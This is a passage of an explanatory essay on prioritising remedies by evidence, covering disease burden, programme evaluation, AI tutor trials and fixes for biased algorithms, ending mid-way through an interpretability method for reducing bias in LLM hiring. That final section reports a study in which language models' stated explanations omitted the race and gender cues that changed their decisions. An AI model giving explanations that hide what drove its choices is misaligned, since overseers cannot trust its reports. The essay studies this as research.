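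But proportional funding has odd results. In 2019, back and neck pain accounted for 3.37% of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together for 3.8%. If research on them were equally tractable, Kitcher's principle would give both pairs almost the same funding, although a typical person with malaria loses far more health than a typical person with back pain. Wang also points out that research can be tractable and still cost too much for what it is likely to achieve. Kitcher's principle bases research budgets on the size of a disease, but that size only limits what the research could be worth.

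### How much of a burden can anyone avert?

The *avertable burden*, the part of a harm that available methods could prevent, is a more useful figure than the total. In 1996, a committee formed under WHO auspices proposed setting research priorities by dividing the burden of each disease into four parts. Fraser describes the scheme and its weaknesses in *Overlooked opportunities for investing in health research and development*.

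| Part of the burden | Research the committee thought it needed |
|---|---|
| Already averted | None specified |
| Avertable cost-effectively, by using existing methods more efficiently | Research on health systems and policy |
| Avertable with existing methods, but at too high a cost | Biomedical research on cheaper alternatives |
| Not yet avertable by any method | Biomedical research on new interventions |

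The committee argued that research on each of the last three parts should get priority roughly in proportion to that part's size. It then considered how likely a new intervention was to succeed and how much research was already under way.

Fraser illustrates the scheme with pneumonia, which had an estimated burden of 172 million DALYs. An effective vaccine against one of the most common causes existed, but few people received it. Research on making this vaccine easier to get would avert more of the burden without changing how much was avertable. Researchers were also testing a new type of vaccine, which might protect very young children. If it worked, some of the burden that nobody could avert would become avertable, though perhaps at too high a price for most countries.

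Three of the committee's assessments, which Fox-Rushby reproduces, show how a large burden can call for different kinds of work. Pneumonia ranked first of 96 causes of disease, and the committee blamed the failure to use existing tools efficiently. It recommended a $15 million, three-year effort to develop a package of care for sick children. Malaria ranked eleventh, and the problem was a lack of tools, so the committee favoured a vaccine, which it thought would take another $50 million and ten years. Leprosy ranked 95th, and the committee gave it low priority. A vaccine would have cost $2,543 per DALY averted, compared with under $50 for drug treatment of patients who came forward.

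The malaria forecast shows how uncertain such judgments are. The committee rated a vaccine's probability of success as high, but WHO did not recommend one for widespread use until 25 years later, in 2021. The burden of malaria was never in doubt during that time. A disease in the "not yet avertable" part of the scheme needs a new remedy, but the classification gives little indication of when one will arrive.

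Fraser identifies four situations in which the scheme breaks down. One is when nobody knows how large a problem is. At the time, only a few countries had systematically studied infections that patients catch in hospital, and many were just beginning to study violence within families. Without a total, researchers have nothing to divide into four parts, and funders may overlook a serious problem because nobody has counted it. In that situation, more type 1 evidence is worth funding.

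The scheme also gives no weight to burden already averted, which is a mistake if the current protection might not last. Fraser's example is the former Soviet Union, where events in the 1990s suggested that the collapse of political structures could badly damage health. It is also unclear what baseline to use when measuring the harm that existing institutions prevent.

Causes that contribute to many diseases at once pose a different difficulty. Murray and Lopez estimated that ten risk factors, including tobacco, accounted for 38% of the global burden of disease, but their list left out social factors such as the status of women. Research on women's status might reduce several diseases a little, and a planner who looks at one disease at a time could miss the combined benefit.

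Finally, global totals can hide local differences. Before an effective vaccine existed, the bacterium Hib gave meningitis to 0.2% of children under five in the 48 contiguous US states and to ten times that share of Alaska's indigenous children. The vaccine then cut the rates sharply. Countries in Asia and Africa hardly used it, and little was known about how common the disease was there. The vaccine worked, but health ministries there didn't know where they needed it, so local surveys could have been more useful than another trial.

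Fraser's alternative is to score research proposals openly against several criteria. In 1999 he ran a workshop in Nairobi for INCLEN, a network of clinical researchers that he directed. Participants scored 25 possible malaria activities from 1 to 5 on each of eight criteria, including feasibility, and added up the scores. This method can include considerations that the committee's scheme leaves out, and outsiders can see how the group reached its ranking.

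Adding scores can favour a project that has almost no chance of success. A project with 5 on seven criteria and 1 for feasibility would get 36 points, beating one with 4 on all eight, which would get 32. Multiplying probabilities avoids this, because a chance close to zero brings the whole product close to zero.

### Finding the broken link

Programme evaluators assess five things in sequence: the need for a programme, the theory of how it will meet that need, its delivery, its effect on the outcome and its cost. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Imagine a city that wants to prevent older people from falling at home by fitting handrails. It picks 1,000 homes at random for the programme and another 1,000 for comparison.

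| Link | Question | How a break might look in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Do many older people fall at home? | Only 10 of the 1,000 comparison homes have a fall in a year |
| Programme theory | Do people fall because they have nothing to hold? | Fitters install rails in 950 homes and people use them, but 198 homes have a fall, against 200 comparison homes |
| Delivery | Do the fitters install the rails? | Fitters reach only 200 homes, and 198 of the 1,000 programme homes have a fall, against 200 comparison homes |
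| Effect | Do falls decline compared with what would have happened anyway? | The number of homes with a fall drops from 250 to 200 in both groups |
| Cost | Could the money prevent more falls elsewhere? | Rails prevent falls at $20,000 each, but exercise classes do so at $2,000 each |

An evaluator who looked only at the programme homes in the row on effect would report a 20% improvement, repeating the mistake made in the Scared Straight film. Once the comparison shows no effect, the evaluator has to check the earlier links to find out why.

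The rows on theory and delivery have identical results for falls. Only the fitters' records distinguish a *theory failure*, where the causal idea behind a remedy is wrong, from an *implementation failure*, where the remedy was not carried out properly.

Suppose that rails prevent 30% of falls where people have them. If every programme home had rails, we would expect falls in about 140 of them, compared with 200 in the comparison group. If only a fifth had rails, the expected difference would shrink from 60 homes to 12. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 18 (one standard deviation) between groups of this size, so the trial could easily miss a remedy that works.

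The two failures should therefore change our confidence by very different amounts. Suppose we began with a 50% chance that the theory is right and rails prevent 30% of falls, and a 50% chance that they do nothing. If the fitters reached 950 homes and the difference was still only two, the chance that the theory is right would drop below 1%. If they reached only 200 homes, the same result would lower it to about 46%.

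An evaluator can't fairly compare only the 200 homes that got rails in the second trial with the comparison group, because people who let the fitters in may be more careful than their neighbours, or more worried about falling. If the rails affect only homes that have them, the evaluator can instead divide the difference between the full groups by the share of homes reached. Here that gives 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 fewer homes with a fall per 1,000 fitted. But the chance variation also grows fivefold, from 18 to 90, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the rails are useless or very good.

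Scared Straight looks like a theory failure, because the California visits improved the teenagers' attitudes as intended but didn't reduce arrests. Fraser's pneumonia example is closer to an implementation failure, because an effective vaccine existed but few people received it. More research into how the vaccine worked would have done little for the people who didn't receive it.

Malekinejad and colleagues make a related distinction between efficacy, which is how well an intervention prevents or treats a disease, and effectiveness, which is whether a proven intervention works in ordinary practice. A remedy can have high efficacy and low effectiveness if, for example, clinics lack staff or local conditions differ from those in the trial.

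Supporters of a failed programme can nearly always say that nobody carried it out properly. Sometimes they are right, but the excuse could protect a useless remedy indefinitely. Evaluators can guard against this by deciding before a trial what counts as adequate delivery, such as handrails fitted in 80% of homes. If the fitters meet that standard and people fall as often as before, the theory that handrails prevent falls is probably wrong. If many cities try and none reaches 80%, handrails may still work in principle, but a donor has little reason to expect the next city's programme to prevent many falls.

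## Does proof of a harm make a working remedy more likely?

Governments spend most of their social budgets on problems that nobody doubts, such as unemployment, school failure and crime. Since the 1960s, evaluators have tested many programmes aimed at these problems, and most have had little effect. If certainty about a problem made remedies likely to work, these programmes would usually succeed.

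### How often do remedies work?

In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), the sociologist Peter Rossi, a leading expert on evaluating social programmes, summed up the early results in a set of half-serious laws. His "iron law" is that the expected net impact of any large social programme, compared with what would have happened without it, is zero. His "stainless steel law" is that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. One reason is that the people who join a programme are often those who would have improved anyway, and better evaluations remove this bias by assigning people at random.

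Rossi admitted that the laws were exaggerated. Pensions and public health insurance had greatly improved the lives of older Americans, and subsidised family planning clinics had reduced births in the areas they served. But most attempts to rehabilitate prisoners had not reduced reoffending, and most new teaching methods did little better than the old ones.

Later counts gave similar results. Baron and Sawhill (2010) found that researchers had tested ten entire US federal social programmes by random assignment since 1990. Nine had weak or no positive effects, including Head Start, a $7 billion preschool programme. Evaluation specialists at the Laura and John Arnold Foundation later counted 13 such trials on their website, Straight Talk on Evidence, and 11 had disappointing results. One of the 11 tested a fund that spent $1.8 billion on bonuses for teachers and principals in struggling districts.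 After four years, test scores had risen by a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. The one clear success among the 13 was a residential programme for teenagers who had dropped out of high school, which raised their earnings by 20% in the third year.

Smaller remedies fail about as often. David Anderson estimated that 75% or more of tested programmes disappoint, and almost ten years later he told 80,000 Hours that the true figure might be a bit higher. He set a high bar, counting a programme as working only if a good trial found large, lasting effects on an important outcome. Trials commissioned by the US government found weak or no positive effects for about 90% of 90 education interventions and about 75% of job-training interventions.

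These figures show that being certain of a problem doesn't guarantee a working remedy. They can't show whether certainty helps at all, because we have no similar set of remedies for doubtful problems. The closest substitute may be the 13,000 trials of new products and strategies that Google and Microsoft ran, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, of which 80 to 90% reportedly had no significant effect. Presumably few of those trials addressed a serious harm, yet they failed about as often as the ones in education. The two sets of trials are too different for a strict comparison, but they give no sign that remedies are more likely to work when the problem is serious.

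### Are the figures too gloomy?

A field can do a lot of good even if most of its projects fail. 80,000 Hours describes a field where 10% of remedies do 10 units of good each and the rest do nothing, so a donor who picks at random does 1 unit on average. Medicine seems to work like this. Larger trials overturn 50 to 80% of promising early results, but treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and childhood leukaemia have still greatly improved health over the past 50 years. A high failure rate is therefore a poor reason to abandon a field, but it does make evidence about the particular remedy important, because nine out of ten donors in the example would achieve nothing.

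Many of the programmes in the federal trials were funding streams that paid for very different local projects. For example, Head Start centres differ in their teachers, curriculum and hours, so a disappointing average could include both good centres and harmful ones.

Tested programmes are also not a random sample, though the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. 80,000 Hours thinks that untested programmes are probably worse, because researchers prefer to study promising ones. Rossi's "zinc law" is that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, since nobody bothers to test one that obviously works. For example, nobody had run a rigorous trial to check that state pensions raise the incomes of retired people. Rossi conceded that the zinc law cannot be verified, because only an evaluation can make us fairly sure that a programme works. Eva Vivalt, whose organisation AidGrade pools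 trials of development programmes, guesses that only 1 to 2% of programmes ever get a randomised trial.

Small trials are a more serious problem for the pessimists. In *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, Brown (2020) agrees with Rossi that relatively few public programmes are effective, but warns that evaluators may reject good ones because their trials were too small. Vivalt found an average effect of about 0.1 standard deviations among development programmes. A trial with 200 people in each group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in six. When Vivalt pooled trials of the same type of programme, 70 to 80% of types had at least one significant benefit. This overstates success, because a programme with many measured outcomes will often appear to improve one of them by chance. Among outcomes that at least three papers had studied, 60 to 70% of the pooled results were still insignificant.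 Small samples can't explain the 90% failure rate in education either, because that review included only trials large enough to detect a meaningful effect.

Even a remedy with good trial results can disappoint in a new place. When the team behind Straight Talk on Evidence urged the federal government to fund home visits, its main example was the Nurse-Family Partnership, in which nurses visit new mothers at home. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* lists the programme's expansion in South Carolina among several exemplary interventions that later evaluations found had little or no effect, despite plenty of attention to delivery.

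### The trials of AI tutors

Learning gaps are about as certain as a social problem can be, because schools measure them every year. In 2026, researchers reported several randomised trials of one proposed remedy, AI tutors (chatbots that explain material and answer students' questions).

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Pairs of pupils used Google's chatbot in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while their teachers planned the lessons and led discussion. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year test of Khanmigo, a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, in remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. In *The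 Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 University of Maryland instructors would add an AI study assistant to their course websites.

| Trial | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 universities | Exams without AI | +0.32 |
| Sierra Leone | Maths test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
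| University of Maryland | Final course grades | −0.37 |

The outcomes in the table differ, so it does not show how one quantity varies from place to place. A course grade can reflect homework and participation as well as exams, and it depends on how the instructor marks. AI can also raise homework marks without teaching the student anything. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning? (2026)*, students who got early access to an AI chatbot scored 2.56 points higher on homework about mathematical proofs than those who had to wait. On an exam without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower, though that gap could be due to chance.

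The size of the Maryland result is doubtful. The loss of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses it was 0.29, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. If it harmed only its users, their average loss must have been nearly two standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), which is hard to believe. With so few instructors, some of the gap could reflect differences in how strictly they marked. Still, the trial gave no sign that the assistant helped. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the university's provost had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

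The Sierra Leone result is more encouraging but imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google ran the trial of its own product, though it hired an outside firm to write and score the tests. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most, and the estimates imply that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

In Tennessee, the reasoning behind the remedy was good. Human tutoring raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil each year. The Khanmigo programme cost about $15. But the median pupil messaged the AI tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and the gains were about what Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from the same practice exercises without AI. The trial is therefore better evidence of whether pupils will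 ask a chatbot for help than of how well a chatbot can teach them.

How students use the AI may matter too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who used it mainly for explanations and faded among those who had it write for them. Since the students chose how to use it, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they wanted to learn. Li and colleagues report that most instructors in their trial made students attempt a problem before the AI gave an answer, which may have helped.

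This variation has little to do with how well anyone had documented the learning gaps. It would be wrong to infer from the gaps that AI tutors would work, or from the Maryland trial that they can't.

### What evidence about causes can do

Evidence about a problem's cause can still raise the chance of finding a remedy. Rossi thought that a programme can fail for any one of three reasons. Its designers may misunderstand what causes the problem, they may understand the cause but choose the wrong way to act on it, or the organisation in charge may deliver the programme badly. Evaluators would call the first two theory failures and the last an implementation failure.

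Suppose a programme's designers have a 60% chance of understanding the cause of a problem. If they do, they have a 60% chance of choosing a suitable way to act on it, and if they choose well, the programme has a 60% chance of being delivered well. Its overall chance of working is then 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A study showing that the problem is twice as large as anyone thought changes none of these figures. A study that establishes the cause raises the first figure to 100% and the programme's chance of working to 36%, which is a big improvement, but the programme would still probably fail.

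In Illinois, knowing about an obstacle to leaving foster care led to a remedy that worked. A child can leave foster care through adoption, but a court must first end the parents' legal rights, which can be difficult. Illinois began paying subsidies to foster parents who became a child's legal guardian, an arrangement that leaves those rights in place. Baron (2013) told Congress that, over nine years in a large randomised trial, the programme increased placements in permanent homes by 8%, cut the average time in foster care by 16% and saved the government $2,300 per child. Trials in other states also succeeded. The obstacle was a legal requirement, so the state could create a way around it. An 8% increase is modest, though, which suggests that other obstacles kept many children in care.

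Rossi's example of prisoner rehabilitation turned out differently. Many programmes rested on the theory that criminality is a personality disorder, and there was a lot of evidence for it. The theory could help explain why one person commits crimes and another, with apparently the same upbringing, does not. But changing people's personalities is hard, and most programmes did not reduce reoffending. Nor did the theory explain why crime rates rise and fall, since the personalities of a whole population do not change that quickly. Age is an even clearer example, because it is one of the best predictors of crime but governments can do little about how many young people a country has.

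A cause is useful to a programme designer only if somebody can change it at a reasonable cost. Social scientists often study causes for other reasons. Rossi complained that they tended to ignore the factors governments control because these account for so little of the variation in people's behaviour.

A remedy can also work when its designers are wrong about the cause. Rossi cites a review that found psychotherapy patients improved by a third of a standard deviation more than people without treatment, whatever type of therapy they had. The types rest on conflicting theories of what makes people ill, so they can't all be right about the cause.

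Knowing why an earlier remedy failed is sometimes the most useful guide to a better one. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal argue in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* that learning software often disappoints because schools struggle to fit it into the timetable and pupils barely use it. They tested whether stronger supervision would help in 83 government boarding schools in India that all had the same software, and reported large gains. More data on how far behind the pupils were would not have shown that supervision was the thing to try.

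Measuring a harm also gives researchers a baseline for testing remedies. An employer can repeat an audit of its hiring software, for example, to check whether a fix has worked. Remedies are much easier to test for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose a remedy prevents a quarter of cases, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the harm normally affects 20% of people, they need about 900 people in each group. If it affects 0.2%, they need about 110,000.

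Researchers who can run trials can test one remedy after another. If each has an independent 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten will work. The Vital City article argues that even 50 attempts can be worthwhile if one of them yields a remedy that others can copy. A well-measured harm therefore improves the odds of eventually finding a remedy, as long as somebody tests each one and drops the failures, but it is little reason to trust the first remedy proposed.

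### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People also make the opposite mistake and doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in *Solution Aversion* with four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime.

In the climate experiment, the researchers described different remedies for global warming and asked people how far they believed the forecasts. When the remedy was a tax or government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as predicted, according to IFLScience. Republicans were less sceptical when the remedy relied on the free market. The science was the same, so the remedy should not have affected whether they believed the forecasts.

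This experiment was not a fair test of whether Democrats do the same because, as Campbell told VICE News, the free-market remedy was not extreme enough for them to object to it. The crime study tested people on the left with gun control, which many of them support. According to a column in the Bangor Daily News (2014), liberals were much more worried about violent intruders when they read that gun control would reduce such violence than when they read that gun control would increase it. In the second case, admitting that intruders are a serious problem would have given them a reason to oppose gun control.

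Campbell and Kay interpret these results as motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to doubt what they wish were false. Some of the effect may instead come from distrust of the writer. A Republican who reads a climate forecast alongside a call for new taxes might suspect that the writer exaggerated the forecast to justify the taxes. That suspicion could be sensible, but it would still be a poor guide to how much the world will warm.

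Disliking a remedy is also different from doubting that it works. Someone could be sure that a carbon tax would cut emissions and still hate it. The participants who changed their minds about the problem were responding to how much they wanted the remedy. That is even less relevant to whether the problem is real than evidence about whether the remedy works.

The size and reliability of the effect are unclear. Duke Today (2014), published by the researchers' own university, reports that they wanted further studies with larger samples and more specific methods. Attempts to repeat two related findings have failed. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers an experiment that presented environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. When Voit and colleagues repeated it in 2026, the appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals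 and conservatives. FORRT's *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives* records a failed 2024 replication of another attempt to persuade conservatives by rewording a message. Neither replication tested solution aversion itself, but both are reasons to put little weight on the 22% figure until another team repeats the climate experiment with a larger sample.

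## What happened when remedies for documented AI harms were tried?

When an AI system causes harm, its owners can correct it or stop using it, and a government can require them to check it. Researchers, journalists and auditors have followed up attempts of each kind in health care, facial analysis, welfare and hiring. None of the five attempts described here was tested in a randomised trial on real patients, claimants or job applicants, so the evidence is weaker than it is for bed nets. Most of the results on health care, facial analysis and welfare date from before 2025, and today's systems may behave differently.

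### A hospital algorithm that used cost to measure need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that these patients get specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits, which are meant to prevent serious complications. The programmes have few places, so hospitals use software to decide who gets one.

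In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who got the same risk score from one widely used software product. The software predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients because they have worse access to care, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

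In this case, the cause of the harm suggested an obvious remedy, which was to predict illness instead of cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested that change on patient data, using a statistic based on how easily a model learns from each group's records. When patients were classed as high-risk by predicted total cost, Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed by 0.47 on this measure (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When they were classed by predicted chronic conditions, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so any remaining difference could be chance. Racial differences persisted among lower-risk patients, though, and some of those patients could have had illnesses that the software missed.

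A 2024 re-analysis, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examines both what the software should predict and which risk factors it should use. It describes the aim as finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Those patients may not be the sickest, because someone with six chronic conditions may be too ill for more nurse visits to help much. Similarly, a disease can cause a large burden that nobody knows how to prevent.

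These analyses compare who would get a place in the programme. They do not measure whether changing the software made patients healthier, which depends on how well the programme works. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 places, and removing the disparity would move 288 of them from healthier patients to Black patients who would otherwise have missed out. If the programme prevents a hospital stay for 10% of the patients who gain places and would have prevented one for 5% of those who lose them, the change prevents about 14 stays. If the programme has no effect, the change prevents no stays, but it would still make the selection fairer, which may be worth doing for its own sake.

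The original finding also came from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. A hospital with different software would have to check that software for the same problem before adopting the correction.

### Facial analysis after public audits

In facial analysis, researchers have measured what happened to commercial products. In May 2017, the Gender Shades project tested three products that classify faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its product as Face++. The test photographs showed members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two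 months later.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. Each gap below is a product's error rate for the group it handled worst minus its error rate for the group it handled best, in percentage points.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
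| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

The audit probably caused at least some of this improvement. All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced theirs. The two companies that the audit left out are a poor comparison group, because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast without any public pressure.

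How much error remained also depends on which guesses are counted. IBM counted only those in which its software was at least 99% confident and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested three systems on photographs of cricketers from eight countries. Among players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, Face++ was right for 99.8% of the men but only 61% of the women. Microsoft's software was right for 99% of the men and 88% of the women, and Amazon's for 99% and 82%. On a set of celebrity photographs, all three had gaps between men and women of less than one percentage point.

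The cricket test included only 369 women from those four places, but a gap of 38 points is far too large to be due to chance. We can't tell from this test whether Face++ got worse after 2018 or had only ever improved on faces like those in the first audit. Either way, a company can pass one test and still have a large problem with people the test left out.

Jaiswal and colleagues also tried to correct a free program, Deepface, by retraining it on 16 of their photographs, one man and one woman from each country. On new photographs, its accuracy for women from the same four places rose from 30% to 89%, but its accuracy for men from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa fell from 100% to 86%. With 32 photographs, accuracy fell less for the men, to 93%, but also rose less for the women, to 80%. Retraining removed most of the women's disadvantage but made the program less accurate for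 the men, and someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

Facial analysis is also used for more than guessing gender. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. So a company could fix the error that Gender Shades measured and still sell software that misidentifies people. All these tests counted mistakes on photographs. They did not measure how many people those mistakes had harmed or how many people corrections had protected.

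### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2023, Amsterdam tested a corrected model on live welfare applications, not just stored data. The city wanted to reduce the harm caused by its own caseworkers' decisions about whom to investigate. Caseworkers refer suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

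Officials also knew how much harm an algorithm could do. The Dutch government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which draws on the city's own data, found that the first version was still almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

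The city responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. Afterward, the model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of each nationality group. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

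The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and neither earlier result was repeated. The model was meant to send fewer people for investigation and to be right more often, but it sent more, and the share who needed investigating barely changed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

The training data may explain the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases in it were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people unless the city raises the score required for a flag. Lighthouse Reports thinks this would have been easy to fix, which would make it an implementation failure rather than a theory failure.

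The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. With a 22% higher rate for women, it would have wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 15 (one standard deviation). A longer pilot might have shown how much of the bias was chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

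The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced caseworkers, leaving no direct comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier record, and the mix of applicants may have changed since then.

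Even with perfect data, the city would have had to choose what to count as bias. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. Among the applicants it flagged, however, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch. It appears biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second.

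The city chose to equalise the first pair, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The correction widened the gap in the second pair. Such trade-offs are unavoidable when groups differ in how many of their applications really need investigating. The correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. In testing, the correction therefore succeeded by the city's chosen measure, but a critic using a different measure could have called it a failure before the pilot began.

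The public record doesn't reflect how the pilot turned out. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch government register, marks Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims made before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and identifies suspicious applications better than staff do. An official in another city who relied on the entry would learn about the promising test results but not the disappointing pilot results.

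### What replaces a withdrawn system?

In November 2023, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. Withdrawal is also a remedy, and in one respect the most certain one, because an unused system can't flag anyone. But applicants care about whether they are investigated without good reason, and that depends on what the city does instead.

After withdrawing Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. While building the system, the city had tested the caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The pilot model had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. For them, the withdrawal replaced one biased process with another, and it is unclear which was worse. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

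Withdrawing the model probably did reduce the total number of needless investigations, though modestly. The model had referred more people than caseworkers had, and about the same share of them needed investigating, so it must have referred more people wrongly. For example, if caseworkers refer 70 of every 1,000 applicants and are wrong about half, they cause 35 needless investigations. A model that refers 100 and is also wrong about half causes 50. Going back to caseworkers would spare 15 people a needless investigation, but 35 would still face one. It would also let through 15 more faulty applications, and some of those applicants may have to repay money later.

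Crediting the withdrawal with ending all 50 needless investigations means comparing the model with no checks at all, which might be a reasonable goal but is not one Amsterdam adopted. The city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and had opposed Smart Check since 2022, thought the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too. Its members wanted the city to address problems such as the rising cost of living and the burden of documenting every change in a claimant's life. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants, and one city councillor wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

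Withdrawing the hospital software would be riskier, because it selects people for help instead of suspicion. If a hospital switched it off and relied on doctors' referrals, Black patients might get more or less than 17.7% of the places. If the hospital closed the programme, the racial gap would disappear, but only because nobody would get extra help.

### Telling a language model not to discriminate

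Employers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to screen job applications. The simplest way to prevent discrimination is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared this with changing the model's internal workings. They gave the model the same CVs under names that suggested different races or genders and measured the difference in how often it recommended an interview.

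Earlier studies had found that anti-bias instructions worked, and in a simple test they worked again, bringing the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. When details about Meta were added to the same instructions, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of 6 to 9%. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2% to 11%. The largest gap across all the tests was 12%.

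In the Meta test, the racial gap disappeared when the commercial models were asked to reason step by step before deciding, but it returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its prompt, find no bias, make an innocent change to the wording and start discriminating without knowing it.

Reading the models' explanations would not have helped. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed on 63 CVs when only the signal of the applicant's race or gender changed, and neither appeared as a reason in its explanations.

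Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what people usually worry about in hiring software. An employer who assumed the usual bias and raised female applicants' scores to compensate would have made these models more biased. To choose a correction, an employer needs to know which groups its own system favours, and general evidence that hiring software can discriminate does not show that.

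The internal remedy works on the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a CV. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about one group and over texts about another. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which acts as a scale from one group to the other. For each CV, they then moved the model's position on this scale to the midpoint between the groups:

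new numbers = old numbers − (position on the scale − midpoint) × direction

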